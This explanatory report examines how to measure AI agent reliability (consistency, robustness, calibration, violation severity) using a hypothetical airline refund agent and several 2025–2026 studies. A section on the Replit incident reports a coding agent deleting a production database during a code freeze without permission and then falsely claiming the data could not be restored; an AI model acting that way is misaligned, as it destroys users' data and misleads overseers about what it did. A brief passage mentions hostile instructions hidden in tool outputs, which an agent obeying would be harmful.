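If the scaffold retries each failed call up to twice, a call fails only when all three attempts fail. That happens 0.2³, or 0.8%, of the time, so all ten calls succeed in 0.992¹⁰, or about 92%, of runs. A few lines of ordinary code produce this improvement without any change to the model, so a high score for handling faults may be due to the scaffold rather than the model. An airline that wants to compare models should use the same scaffold for each and run the tests both with and without automatic retries.

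This matters for the Princeton results. Rabanser and colleagues injected faults into 20% of calls, and describe the agent as retrying. In their pseudocode, however, the test software itself makes up to three attempts to recover before it shows the agent an error, and the attempts succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. An error therefore reaches the agent on only

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1%

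of calls. If a run has ten calls, about four runs in five contain no visible error at all.

Retries work only if the next attempt has a fresh chance of success. When a tool is down for the afternoon, the scaffold gets the same error three times, and retrying does not change the 11% figure. Each payment request should also carry a reference number so that the payment system can recognise a repeat.

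### ReliabilityBench

Gupta's benchmark combines repetition, rewording and faults in a measure the paper calls a reliability surface, R(k, ε, λ). R is pass^k (the chance that k runs of a task all succeed), averaged over all tasks at perturbation level ε and fault level λ. At ε = 0.1, the test software replaces words with synonyms, changes date formats and reorders the customer's conditions. At 0.2 it also adds irrelevant details, paraphrases and corrections partway through. The fault level is roughly the share of tool calls that fail. The perturbation level has no natural unit, so 0.2 is not necessarily twice as hard as 0.1.

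The experiment covered 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gupta tested two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, each with two agent designs. The ReAct design alternates reasoning with actions, and the Reflexion design adds a step in which the agent reviews its own failures. Each agent ran each task twice at three perturbation levels and two fault levels, so the "surface" consists of six measured points, all at k = 2.

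Gemini succeeded in 155 of 160 runs (96.9%) with the original wording and 141 of 160 (88.1%) at ε = 0.2, counting both agent designs and both fault levels together. A gap of 14 would be unlikely to arise by chance if the runs were independent. But the runs cover only 20 tasks, eight times each, and two tasks going from always succeeding to always failing would add 16 failures. The result is reasonable evidence that rewording hurt these agents on some tasks, but a poor estimate of how much it would hurt them on new ones. GPT-4o's success rate fell by about 6 points, but on the same 20 tasks, so that result has the same limitation.

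The sample is too small for the paper's finer comparisons:

| Comparison | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Rate limits only, against a mixture of faults | 75 and 77 of 80 |
| ReAct against Reflexion, Gemini, at ε = 0.2 | 72 and 69 of 80 |
| GPT-4o against Gemini, all settings | 3 fewer, out of 480 |

Gupta concludes from the top row that rate limits, which a service imposes when it receives too many requests, do the most damage, and from the middle row and similar results that simpler agents are more robust. Either conclusion could be true, but a gap of two or three runs is too small to establish it. Gupta also advises readers to expect 70–80% in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark, but these data don't support any general conversion from benchmark scores to production performance.

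The paper's claim that faults do more damage than rewording is also doubtful. It reports that faults lowered ReAct's score by 7.5 points and Reflexion's by 10, but another of its tables gives exactly the same losses for rewording, so one set may be a copying error. Half of Gemini's 160 runs with the original wording had faults, yet only five of the 160 failed, so faults cannot have lowered its score much there.

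Newer models have replaced both Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, so the percentages no longer describe the models a company would buy. The design is still useful, particularly for testing rewording and faults together, because a customer may well make an unusual request on a day when the database is slow.

### Why rewording can do more harm than a broken tool

Most of the models that Rabanser and colleagues tested, some of them from as recently as spring 2026, coped well with faults and format changes. Paraphrases still separated the models. The robustness ratios on Princeton's leaderboard show the pattern:

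| Change | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Data formats and tool interfaces | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased requests | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

The researchers call this counterintuitive, since a server error seems more serious than a rephrased sentence. The gap exists partly because the test's automatic retries keep most faults from reaching the agent. Rabanser and colleagues also acknowledge that their format changes leave out much of what happens in practice, such as a redesigned database, a new version of an interface or a document with a different layout.

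Another likely reason is that an error message alerts the agent to the problem. If the refund agent receives "service unavailable", it can try again. If it mistakes a refund request for a request for a new date, every tool responds normally and the agent continues with the wrong task.

Xu and colleagues found some evidence for this by altering the tools given to the model Hunyuan-3-High. Removing a tool or advertising one that didn't exist lowered the success rate by about 5 percentage points, while giving a working tool a false description lowered it by 21. They point out that the falsely described tool still runs and returns no error. Each type of change was tested in only about 20 runs, so 21 points means a net loss of four successful runs, and the tasks differed between types.

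The effect of paraphrasing also depends on the task. When Rabanser and colleagues paraphrased the requests in τ-bench's customer service tasks, most of the leading models lost little accuracy. Several lost much more on GAIA, a benchmark of open-ended research questions. The researchers suggest that a customer service agent has only a few valid sequences of actions to choose from, which limits the damage a misreading can do. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a different web search and drift further away with each step. These results are more encouraging for a refund agent with a handful of tools than for an agent that searches a company's whole document archive.

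### Faults that do not go away

A test in which most faults were permanent had a very different result. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, built software that sits between an agent and its tools and can return an error or corrupt, delay or withhold a response. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. To choose a realistic mixture of faults, the researchers had a language model classify 57,240 developer discussions of problems and proposed fixes from 1,774 public MCP projects. About 71% of the faults in the mixture were explicit error messages, and about 19% were wrong or malformed responses that arrived without any error.

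The tests covered two open models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, in three scaffolds on 25 tasks. Another language model graded task completion, and the average score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10 when the faults were switched on. Yet the agents finished between 88% and 97% of their runs without crashing or running out of time, depending on the model and scaffold. An airline that monitored only whether conversations ended would have missed most of this decline.

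The difference from Princeton's result is probably largely due to how long the faults lasted. In the mixture that Iannillo and colleagues used, 91% of the faults were permanent, meaning that the tool failed on every later call, so retries couldn't help. Developers rarely report faults that clear by themselves, so permanent faults are overrepresented in public reports. The researchers therefore present their mixture as a stress test and make no claim about how often tools fail in practice. Part of the loss was also unavoidable, because an agent that correctly tells the user that a tool is down has behaved well but hasn't completed the task.

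The study is a good example of how to use a baseline. Iannillo and colleagues ran each task without their software, with the software installed but idle, and with the faults active. The first two conditions gave statistically indistinguishable results, so the software itself wasn't causing the losses. Agents gave plausible answers without properly using the tools in 27 of the 450 runs with faults and in 21 of the 450 runs with the software idle. Without the baseline, the 27 cases might have looked like a reaction to broken tools. In one run, an agent did a set of unit conversions from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. A refund agent that did the same might quote fare conditions from memory, and its answers would be wrong once the airline changed them.

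The larger model kept no greater share of its fault-free score than the smaller one, although the uncertainty is too wide to rule out a modest advantage. The scaffold seemed to matter more. Agents built with LangChain, a popular toolkit, lost less of their score than agents in the other two scaffolds, but the statistical evidence is borderline for both comparisons. Agents in one of those scaffolds also made many more tool calls and so met more faults. Agents built with OpenAI's toolkit met slightly fewer faults than the LangChain agents but still lost more, which is consistent with the idea that the scaffold's error handling is important. Iannillo and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, and both of their models come from the same family.

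### Missing and misleading information

Xu and colleagues tested ten recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on two sets of 25 tasks. APEX-Agents contains work from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and Toolathlon contains long tasks across ordinary software applications. The researchers made 12 altered versions of each task, each changing one of four things: the user's request, the written procedures, the information carried over from earlier work, or the description of the tools. For each of the four, they removed something necessary in one version, added something irrelevant in another, and replaced something true with something false in a third.

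Only the irrelevant additions are harmless changes, like paraphrases. When information was missing, a simulated user supplied it only if the agent asked. False information tests whether an agent checks what it reads. Xu and colleagues describe an outdated policy document that leads a customer service agent to approve a refund that current rules forbid. An airline can expect all three problems sooner or later, but an agent may handle one well and another badly, so an average score across them is hard to interpret.

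| | Original | Altered | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents, average of ten models | 70.3 | 55.0 | 21.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 5.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 15.8% |
| Toolathlon, average of ten models | 25.0 | 18.4 | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.0 | 29.7 | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32.0 | 28.3 | 11.6% |

All ten models scored lower on the altered tasks in both sets, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The figures for single models are much less reliable, because each model ran each original task only once. Claude Opus 5 scored 32% on Toolathlon by solving eight of the 25 original tasks. If it had failed one of those eight, its baseline would have been 28% and the whole loss would have disappeared. This table doesn't give a company enough evidence to choose between these two models.

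The most harmful type of alteration also differed between the two sets. In the five models for which Xu and colleagues had complete data, changes to the written procedures hurt most on APEX-Agents. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request was far more damaging than any other alteration. An airline can't tell from either result which of its own documents or messages its agent depends on most, so it would have to test that itself.

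The researchers also read the records of 30 cases in which one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had solved the original task but failed an altered version. In 27 of them, the agent never expressed doubt about a value or conclusion. In 13, its first error was to accept a false value and carry it through to the end. Because the original tasks were not run repeatedly, it is unclear how many of the 30 would have failed without the alteration.

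An agent can use more tokens on altered tasks even when it succeeds. Hunyuan-3-High used 73% more tokens on average in successful runs with altered inputs, but the median hardly changed, because most runs used about as many tokens as before and a few used far more. A robustness ratio based on accuracy doesn't measure this increase.

### Ordinary variation and deliberate attack

None of the changes in these tests are meant to cause harm. Rabanser and colleagues and Iannillo and colleagues both exclude attackers. The tests' scores estimate average-case robustness. If s(x) is the agent's chance of success when a request arrives in form x, average-case robustness is the mean of s(x) over the forms that ordinary customers use. Worst-case robustness is the lowest s(x) over all the forms that someone could choose.

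The gap between the two can be very large. Suppose the refund agent handles 99 wordings in 100 correctly and wrongly pays out on the other one. If honest customers pick their wording at random, 1% of them get a wrong result. A fraudster who tries wordings at random has a 63% chance of finding the bad one within 100 attempts and a 99% chance within 500. One who learns from each refusal will probably need fewer attempts. After that, the fraudster can reuse and share that wording, so the agent's 99% success rate offers almost no protection.

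Testing more random paraphrases gives a more precise estimate of average performance, but it will not close this gap. An attacker looks for the rare failure that a random sample is likely to miss. The airline needs a separate security test, in which skilled people or software search for failures and adapt to what the agent does. Xu and colleagues cite one of the benchmarks built for this purpose, AgentDojo, which measures whether agents follow hostile instructions hidden in the data that their tools return.

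Some failures look harmless until an attacker exploits them. Rabanser and colleagues describe an agent that skips the identity check because the caller has volunteered a booking reference. The caller is the real account holder, and the agent changes the booking correctly. In a test with honest customers, this shortcut might never lead to a wrong payment, but anyone who guesses or steals a reference could use it. Even a thorough search can miss this kind of flaw, so the airline should also build the identity check into the account tool, just as it can build the $500 limit into the payment tool.

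## Checking whether the agent knows when it will fail, and how bad its failures are

Suppose an airline tests two refund agents, and both decide the same 70 of 100 requests correctly in every run, so their accuracy and outcome consistency are identical. The first agent reports low confidence on most of the 30 requests it gets wrong, so the airline can pass those to staff. The second reports 95% confidence on every request. The agents' errors can also differ in how much harm they do. One agent may refuse valid refunds, which a supervisor can correct the next day, while the other may pay refunds to strangers, which is harder to undo.

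### Three measures of confidence

The tester needs a stated confidence for each run to compare with its result. After each run, Rabanser and colleagues show the agent its full conversation and ask it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They chose this method because companies that use a model through a provider's interface usually can't see its internal probabilities.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of success. A calibrated agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it states 80%. To measure how far an agent departs from this, the tester sorts the runs into bins by confidence (Princeton uses ten bins of equal width) and averages the gaps:

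calibration error = Σ_b (n_b/N) × |a_b − c_b|,

where N is the total number of runs, n_b is the number in bin b, a_b is the success rate in that bin and c_b is the average stated confidence. Researchers call this the expected calibration error.

Discrimination is how well an agent's stated confidence separates its successes from its failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means the separation is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

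The Brier error penalises poor calibration and poor discrimination together. It is the average squared gap between the stated confidence c and the outcome y, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

Brier error = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)².

The table applies all three measures to agents that succeed on 70 of 100 requests. The first two follow an example by Rabanser and colleagues, and the third is invented.

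| Agent | Stated confidence | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 70% on every request | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Sharp | 95% on its 70 successes, 30% on its 30 failures | 0.125 | 1.00 | 0.029 |
| Blurred | 90% on 60 successes and 12 failures, 40% on 10 successes and 18 failures | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.17 |

The flat agent is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which requests it got wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point about any predictor that always states its average success rate. The flat agent's Brier error is 0.70 × 0.30² + 0.30 × 0.70² = 0.21.

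The sharp agent is worse calibrated, because it always succeeds when it states 95% and always fails when it states 30%. Its Brier error is still only 0.70 × 0.05² + 0.30 × 0.30² = 0.029.

If every run in a bin has the same stated confidence, the Brier error splits exactly into two parts:

Brier error = Σ_b (n_b/N)(a_b − c_b)² + Σ_b (n_b/N) a_b(1 − a_b).

The first part comes from miscalibration, and the second from giving successes and failures the same confidence score. The sharp agent's error is all miscalibration, which the airline can correct after enough test runs by reading "95%" as "almost certainly right" and "30%" as "almost certainly wrong". Relabelling would not help the flat agent, because all of its error comes from giving every task the same score.

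### Which requests go to a person

Suppose the airline lets the agent decide alone when its confidence is above 50% and sends other requests to staff. Staff then get the 30 requests the sharp agent would have failed, and none of its errors reach customers. The flat agent's confidence is above 50% on every request, so it decides them all alone and customers receive all 30 wrong decisions.

Real agents are more like the blurred one. The blurred agent would decide 72 requests alone and get 12 of them wrong, an error rate of 17% instead of 30%. Staff would handle the other 28, including ten that the agent would have got right. Its AUROC of 0.73 is close to the highest on Princeton's leaderboard, 0.75. An agent with a good score by current standards can therefore still leave an airline with far more than one wrong outcome in a hundred.

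The best cut-off depends on costs. If a review costs r and a wrong decision costs L on average, the agent should decide alone when its expected loss, (1 − c)L, is less than r. That gives a cut-off of

c > 1 − r/L.

With a $5 review and a $50 average loss, the cut-off is 90%. With a $500 loss, the cut-off rises to 99%, so the airline may want different cut-offs for different kinds of request. The rule works only if the agent's confidence is calibrated. If the agent states 95% confidence but succeeds 75% of the time, each unreviewed decision in the $50 case costs the airline $12.50 on average, more than twice the price of a review. An airline that doubts the confidence figures can still use their ranking, as Rabanser and colleagues suggest, by letting the agent decide the most confident half of requests and sending the rest to staff.

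The airline should ask the refund agent after it has reached a decision but before the payment tool runs. Under Princeton's method, the question comes after the task is finished, when the agent would already have paid.

Some evidence supports concentrating checks on steps that change records. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared successful and unsuccessful runs on τ-bench, where these steps made up only 14% to 18% of all steps. On airline tasks, each extra or missing step of this kind cut the odds of success by 87% to 96%, depending on the model, compared with 4% to 19% for lookups. Part of this difference arises because the benchmark scores the final database, which lookups cannot change.

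Cuadron and colleagues then had a simulated customer confirm each change before it took effect, reminded the agent of the rules at the same point, and trimmed the conversation history. On corrected airline tasks, the success rate of an agent using the open model Qwen3-Thinking rose from 58.5% to 78.2%, while GPT-5's rose only from 78.9% to 82.0%. A real customer could confirm the date of a flight but can't be relied on to reject a refund that is too generous.

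### How well current agents predict their failures

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) tested agents on 100 difficult programming tasks. After each attempt, a reviewing agent that could read the code but not the test results estimated the chance of success:

| Model family | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini | 77% | 22% |
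| Claude | 61% | 27% |

Asking Gemini for its confidence before the attempt did not help, because its estimates averaged 99% and so barely distinguished one task from another. Asking for an adversarial review instead of a standard one reduced the share of failures given at least 70% confidence from 72% to 45%, which still leaves many failures undetected.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found overconfidence with all three methods it tested. It suggests that a model asked for a rating after committing to an action tends to justify that action. The paper concludes that the scores are useful for ranking but need recalibration before use as probabilities.

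Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton found more encouraging results on calibration, which had improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. The researchers suggest that success is easier to predict in customer service, where the agent has few possible actions and the simulated customer's replies may give more clues than a web search about how the task went.

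However, the upward trend on τ-bench should give an airline little comfort, even though that benchmark most resembles its own work. Improvement started from a very low level, and all the agents were still overconfident, most of them severely. For most of them, confidence was no use in telling which runs had succeeded, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 could pick out their successes even modestly well. On GAIA, most agents had some ability to do this, but it hadn't grown.

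The τ-bench figures are also noisy. Each agent ran 26 tasks five times, and even if those 130 runs were independent, chance alone could move an AUROC by about 0.1 in either direction.

The Brier error should be compared with a baseline, just as robustness should. An agent with accuracy p that always stated p as its confidence would have a Brier error of p(1 − p). Princeton reports 1 minus the Brier error, so higher is better. The most accurate agent on its leaderboard succeeds 80% of the time and scores 0.81, but would have scored 0.84 by stating 80% every time. By the same calculation, 12 of the 15 agents score worse than they would have by always stating their own overall accuracy.

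The comparison is a little harsh, because an agent doesn't have its average accuracy in advance, and its varying confidence may still help to rank requests. But a company that has tested the agent knows that average. Until the agent's confidence predicts success better than the average does, the company should estimate the chance of success from its test records and use the agent's confidence at most to rank requests.

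Training can improve an agent's confidence estimates, but the better scores may be misleading. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), training lowered average confidence from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%, while individual steps succeeded 5.7% of the time. The paper attributes much of the improvement in calibration and Brier error to the agent learning that success was rare. An agent that switched from always stating 47.5% to always stating 5.7% would cut its Brier error from 0.23 to 0.05 without learning anything about which steps fail. The paper therefore uses AUROC and the success rate among the most confident attempts to judge whether the agent can tell successes from failures. It found some gains within tasks, but in one set of tests, training did little to help the agent choose between whole tasks.

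### When the answer key is wrong

The faulty airline tasks in τ-bench made agents look overconfident as well as less accurate. Suppose an agent states 90% confidence on each of 100 tasks and gets 90 right. If the answer key wrongly marks 20 of those 90 as failures, the test records only 70 successes and a calibration error of 0.20, even though the agent's confidence was accurate.

An audit by Cuadron and colleagues identified the 24 tasks that Princeton removed. In one task, a customer complained about a delayed flight. The airline's policy allows a compensation certificate only after the customer has changed or cancelled the booking, and this customer wanted to do neither. But the answer key required a $150 certificate, so an agent that correctly gave nothing failed. In another task, the answer key listed tickets for Aarav Sanchez and Evelyn Wilson, when the customer had asked for Raj Sanchez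 and Liam Wilson.

In an early 2026 copy of Princeton's results for 13 agents, the median calibration score (1 minus the calibration error) is 0.55 on all 50 tasks, according to the *Benchmark* page for the original set, and 0.71 on the 26 tasks that remain after removing the bad ones. The median AUROC hardly changes, from 0.54 to 0.53. Removing the bad tasks brought the agents' success rates closer to their stated confidence, but that confidence was no better at telling successes from failures.

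The cleaned set may still have problems. Cuadron and colleagues judged that 31 of the 50 airline instructions lacked necessary detail, for instance by telling the agent to charge "the credit card" when the customer had two. The cleaned set drops only 24 tasks, so at least seven of those 31 remain unless someone corrected their wording. Before blaming its own agent for overconfidence, an airline should have a person check a sample of the tasks where the agent was confident but was marked as failing.

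### Broken rules and serious harm

Rabanser and colleagues define compliance as the share of tasks in which the agent broke none of the rules. If an agent pays the correct refund but skips the required identity check, the task counts as a success for accuracy but a violation for compliance.

Severity describes how bad the violations are. Rabanser and colleagues give low-severity violations a weight of 0.25, medium ones 0.5 and high ones 1.0. For each run with a violation, they take the highest weight. If v is the share of runs with a violation and w is the average weight in those runs, then

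safety score = 1 − v × w.

An agent that commits minor breaches in 10% of runs scores 1 − 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.975. An agent that commits the most serious breaches in 2.5% of runs gets the same score, 1 − 0.025 × 1.0 = 0.975. Over 100,000 requests, the first would produce 10,000 minor breaches, such as slightly misstating the policy, and the second would produce 2,500 serious ones, such as revealing another customer's data.

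This happens because the scale rates the gravest breach as only four times as bad as a minor one. If a minor breach costs the airline $2 and a grave one $5,000, the expected losses are 20 cents and $125 per request. The scale also stops at 1.0, so leaking one customer's address can count as much as leaking everyone's. Reporting v and w separately helps, and the airline should also count the gravest breaches on their own.

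Rabanser and colleagues found much lower violation rates in the most recent models. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund, which is worrying because the agent's main job is to pay refunds. The researchers describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but the severity figures for good agents are based on very few cases. An agent with 99% compliance over 130 runs has about one violation, so its severity score describes a single incident. An agent with no grave violations in 130 independent runs could still commit them at a rate of up to about 2.3%, with 95% confidence.

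### Using a language model as the judge

Rabanser and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge to read the trajectories and find violations, arguing that the possible harms are too varied for fixed rules. They instruct the judge to quote evidence and consider context. For example, reading a customer her own booking details is acceptable, but reading out someone else's is a violation. They acknowledge that the judge has reliability problems, and they plan to add checks that people have validated.

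A small rate of false alarms matters a great deal when violations are rare. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of runs, and the judge catches 90% of violations but wrongly flags 2% of clean runs. It will flag

0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 2.9%

of runs, and more than two-thirds of those flags will be false. An agent with a true violation rate of 5% will have 6.4% of its runs flagged, so it looks about twice as bad as the first agent when it is really five times as bad. If people check a large enough sample of both flagged and unflagged runs, they can estimate the judge's two error rates and correct for them:

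true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

Princeton's judge scores each error from 0 to 10, and its instructions describe scores of 6 to 8 as high severity, with exposure of personal data as an example. The later calculation counts scores above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium and gives them half the full weight. Errors reported as "medium" in the results may therefore be ones the judge rated as high.

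The airline can run fixed checks on the refund agent's tool log to see whether the agent verified the customer's identity, followed the $500 limit and refunded the right amount. It can use the model judge only for questions that need interpretation, such as whether the agent misstated the policy.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, who had been testing the agent. According to Fortune (2025), the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and the agent deleted it during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any changes to live systems.

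Most of the details come from Lemkin's own posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a statement reproduced by NDTV that the agent had deleted data from the production database, and called this "unacceptable". When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run commands without permission and had panicked. The agent generated that reply after the event, so it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion.

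The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data by rolling the system back, but he recovered it anyway. The Stack quotes a description of the rollback feature that says it covers database changes. Lemkin told Fortune that if it happened again, he would challenge what the agent told him.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that two of their measures could have given warning. Analyzing error severity would reveal destructive actions, and testing with reworded instructions would show whether a rule against deleting the database held in different contexts. Both could plausibly have worked, but only if the test gave the agent a chance to delete something important. Such a deletion might also be too rare to appear in a test. If an agent makes one in every 1,000 sessions, a test of 130 independent sessions has only a 12% chance of catching it.

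Measuring compliance would probably have given the better early warning, because smaller violations are more frequent. Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin had already complained of "rogue changes", overwritten code and invented data before he discovered the deletion on the ninth day. He still seemed positive about the product at the end of the eighth day. A running count of unauthorised changes would have shown that the agent didn't reliably respect limits before any of those changes was disastrous. Calibration is relevant to the false claim about the rollback, because a statement of doubt would have prompted Lemkin to check sooner.

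Replit responded mainly by changing the software around the agent. Fortune reports that the company began automatically separating development and production databases, improved its rollback system, and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. The same mistaken command would do much less harm in a development copy, and a working backup would make the loss temporary. How bad a failure is therefore depends on the environment as well as the agent, so a test in a harmless copy has to record what the command would have done to the real system.

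### Whether confidence and severity belong to reliability

A critic could accept all these measures and still object that they have nothing to do with reliability. Avižienis and colleagues list reliability and safety as separate attributes of dependability. An agent that hands every request to staff is safe but completes no refunds, so it is unreliable for that task. Another agent might handle 99,999 requests in 100,000 correctly and expose the whole customer database on the remaining one. It would be highly reliable by most standards but too unsafe for an airline to use.

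The critic is right about what the words mean. Confidence and severity fall outside the narrow definition of reliability, though they belong in a reliability profile. Rabanser and colleagues themselves match only consistency and robustness to reliability in the classical sense. They match their safety measures to the separate attribute of safety, and describe predictability as a system's awareness of how likely it is to fail.

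Confidence can still affect the reliability of the whole service. Suppose the airline also permits handovers for low confidence, and staff decide every request they receive correctly. With the blurred agent, 60 requests in 100 end in a correct automatic decision and 28 go to staff, so the service succeeds on 88% of requests, although the agent alone succeeds on 70%. With the flat agent, the airline would have to choose the 28 at random, and the service would succeed on about 78%, a difference due entirely to discrimination.

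The airline can account for severity by applying the classical formula to only the most serious failures. If each request independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exposing another customer's data, the chance of handling 100,000 requests without an exposure is about 37%. Aviation regulators set targets by severity, and Rabanser and colleagues cite a target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. An airline could tolerate one wrongly refused refund in a hundred but set a far stricter limit on payments to strangers.

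## Whether higher accuracy brings reliability with it

Suppose the airline has just finished testing its refund agent when the model's provider releases a version with higher benchmark scores. Testing with repeated runs, reworded requests and injected faults costs money, so the airline may ask whether it still needs these tests if it can buy a more accurate model.

Higher accuracy automatically improves reliability in the narrow sense, provided that the test tasks and conditions match those in use. If an agent's success rate on such a test rises from 98% to 99%, its chance of handling 100 requests without a failure rises from 13% to 37%, assuming that failures are independent. But a published score is based on someone else's tasks, often from a single run under fixed conditions. It also leaves out most of the reliability profile, so the airline needs to know whether the rest improves with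 accuracy.

### The Princeton study's overall result

Rabanser and colleagues examined this question using 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in a study published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. The models were released between March 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) and May 2026 (Gemini 3.5 Flash). The researchers ran each model on the GAIA questions and corrected τ-bench tasks described earlier, with one scaffold per benchmark, and combined the results into an overall reliability score.

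Accuracy rose steadily over the period, but the overall reliability score rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, where, according to Princeton's tracker, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The three companies' models had similar scores, so the researchers think the weakness is industry-wide. They suggest that τ-bench's structured tasks make consistent behaviour easier, but say the difficulty of the benchmarks or the test protocol may also explain the difference.

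The newest models in the study are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both from April 2026, and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Companies have since released newer models, including Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the model announced in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The tracker still listed 15 agents in late November 2026, so the measured trend stops in May. The team plans to test other scaffolds, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex.

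### Whether reliability takes care of itself at high accuracy

Two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, like the two 60% agents described earlier. Rabanser and colleagues accept that their reliability measures would be redundant for a perfectly accurate agent, since it would also be perfectly consistent and could state 100% confidence every time and be right. They compare it to a classifier that makes no errors and therefore cannot make more errors for one group of people than for another. But they argue that current agents are far from perfect accuracy, and that researchers keep building harder benchmarks as agents improve.

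Agents seem far from perfect scores on enterprise work. *Messier* (2026), which collects results from many agent benchmarks, took the best result any model had achieved on each task. These results averaged only 0.57 out of 1 on enterprise workflows, the lowest of five groups of benchmarks.

But accuracy begins to constrain consistency well before it reaches 100%. If an agent's average success rate, a, is at least 50%, its outcome consistency cannot be lower than (2a − 1)². It reaches that minimum when every task has the same chance of success. Similarly, pass^5 must lie between a⁵ and a.

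| Accuracy | Lowest possible outcome consistency | Possible range of pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.36 | 33% to 80% |
| 95% | 0.81 | 77% to 95% |
| 99% | 0.96 | 95% to 99% |

When an agent is 80% accurate, roughly the highest accuracy on Princeton's leaderboard, repeated runs can still reveal a great deal about its reliability. At 99%, they can add only a little, so the objection that higher accuracy brings reliability with it is largely right about consistency of outcome.

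Accuracy does not limit robustness or the severity of failures in this way. The objection holds for robustness only if "perfect accuracy" already covers every wording of a request and every tool failure, and nobody can establish that without running the robustness tests that perfect accuracy is supposed to replace.

In *New Paper*, a blog post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan describe accuracy as being about how often agents fail and reliability as being about the nature of those failures. They concede that if failures are rare enough, their nature might not matter, and they list this among the reasons they could be wrong. For high-stakes unattended work, they put that threshold at the 99.9% to 99.999% mentioned earlier, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it.

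They also concede that progress on reliability, though slower, may not be slow. A straight line through the preprint's results would reach a reliability score of 100% in about three years. They don't expect progress to follow that line, because they think that going from 90% to 99% is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%, but they present this as a guess.

### How far the overall score depends on accuracy

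The study claims that its measures are independent of raw accuracy. This could mean that an agent can score well on them at any level of accuracy, or that accuracy and the scores are unrelated among real agents. An outside review of the preprint on PREreview, an open peer review site, suggested checking how the measures correlate with each other across models, because correlated measures would count the same property twice. It also questioned weighting them equally.

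The overall score is a plain average of three parts:

overall = (consistency + robustness + (1 − Brier error)) / 3.

The consistency part averages the scores for outcomes, trajectories and resources, and the robustness part averages those for faults, formats and paraphrases. The Brier part depends on accuracy whenever an agent's confidence doesn't adjust to its results. If an agent always states 90% confidence and succeeds with probability p, this part equals

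1 − [p × 0.1² + (1 − p) × 0.9²] = 0.19 + 0.8p.

The agent scores 0.35 at 20% accuracy and 0.83 at 80%, although it is no better at judging its own work. That difference alone changes the overall score by 0.16.

An agent could avoid this by accurately estimating its chance of success. On the Brier part, an agent that succeeds 20% of the time and always states 20% confidence scores 0.84, the same as one that succeeds 80% of the time and always states 80%. A weak agent can therefore do well on this part, but the weak agents on the leaderboard are overconfident, so they don't.

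The correlations below are calculated from the rounded figures in the published table for all 15 agents. A correlation of 1 means that a score rises with accuracy in an exact straight line, and 0 means no linear relationship.

| Part of the score | Top-ranked agent | Bottom-ranked agent | Contribution to the overall gap | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.033 | 0.54 |
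| Robustness | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.007 | 0.31 |
| 1 − Brier error | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.137 | 0.93 |
| Overall | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.177 | 0.92 |

The Brier part accounts for 77% of the gap between the top and bottom agents. The two lower correlations are rough estimates, because there are only 15 agents and many belong to the same families. Their 95% intervals run from 0.04 to 0.82 for consistency and from −0.24 to 0.71 for robustness.

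The bottom row gives some support to the view that reliability testing is redundant. Ranking these agents by overall reliability produces nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy, so the overall score adds little for a buyer who already knows their accuracy. In practice, the study's claim that reliability is independent of accuracy does not hold for that score.

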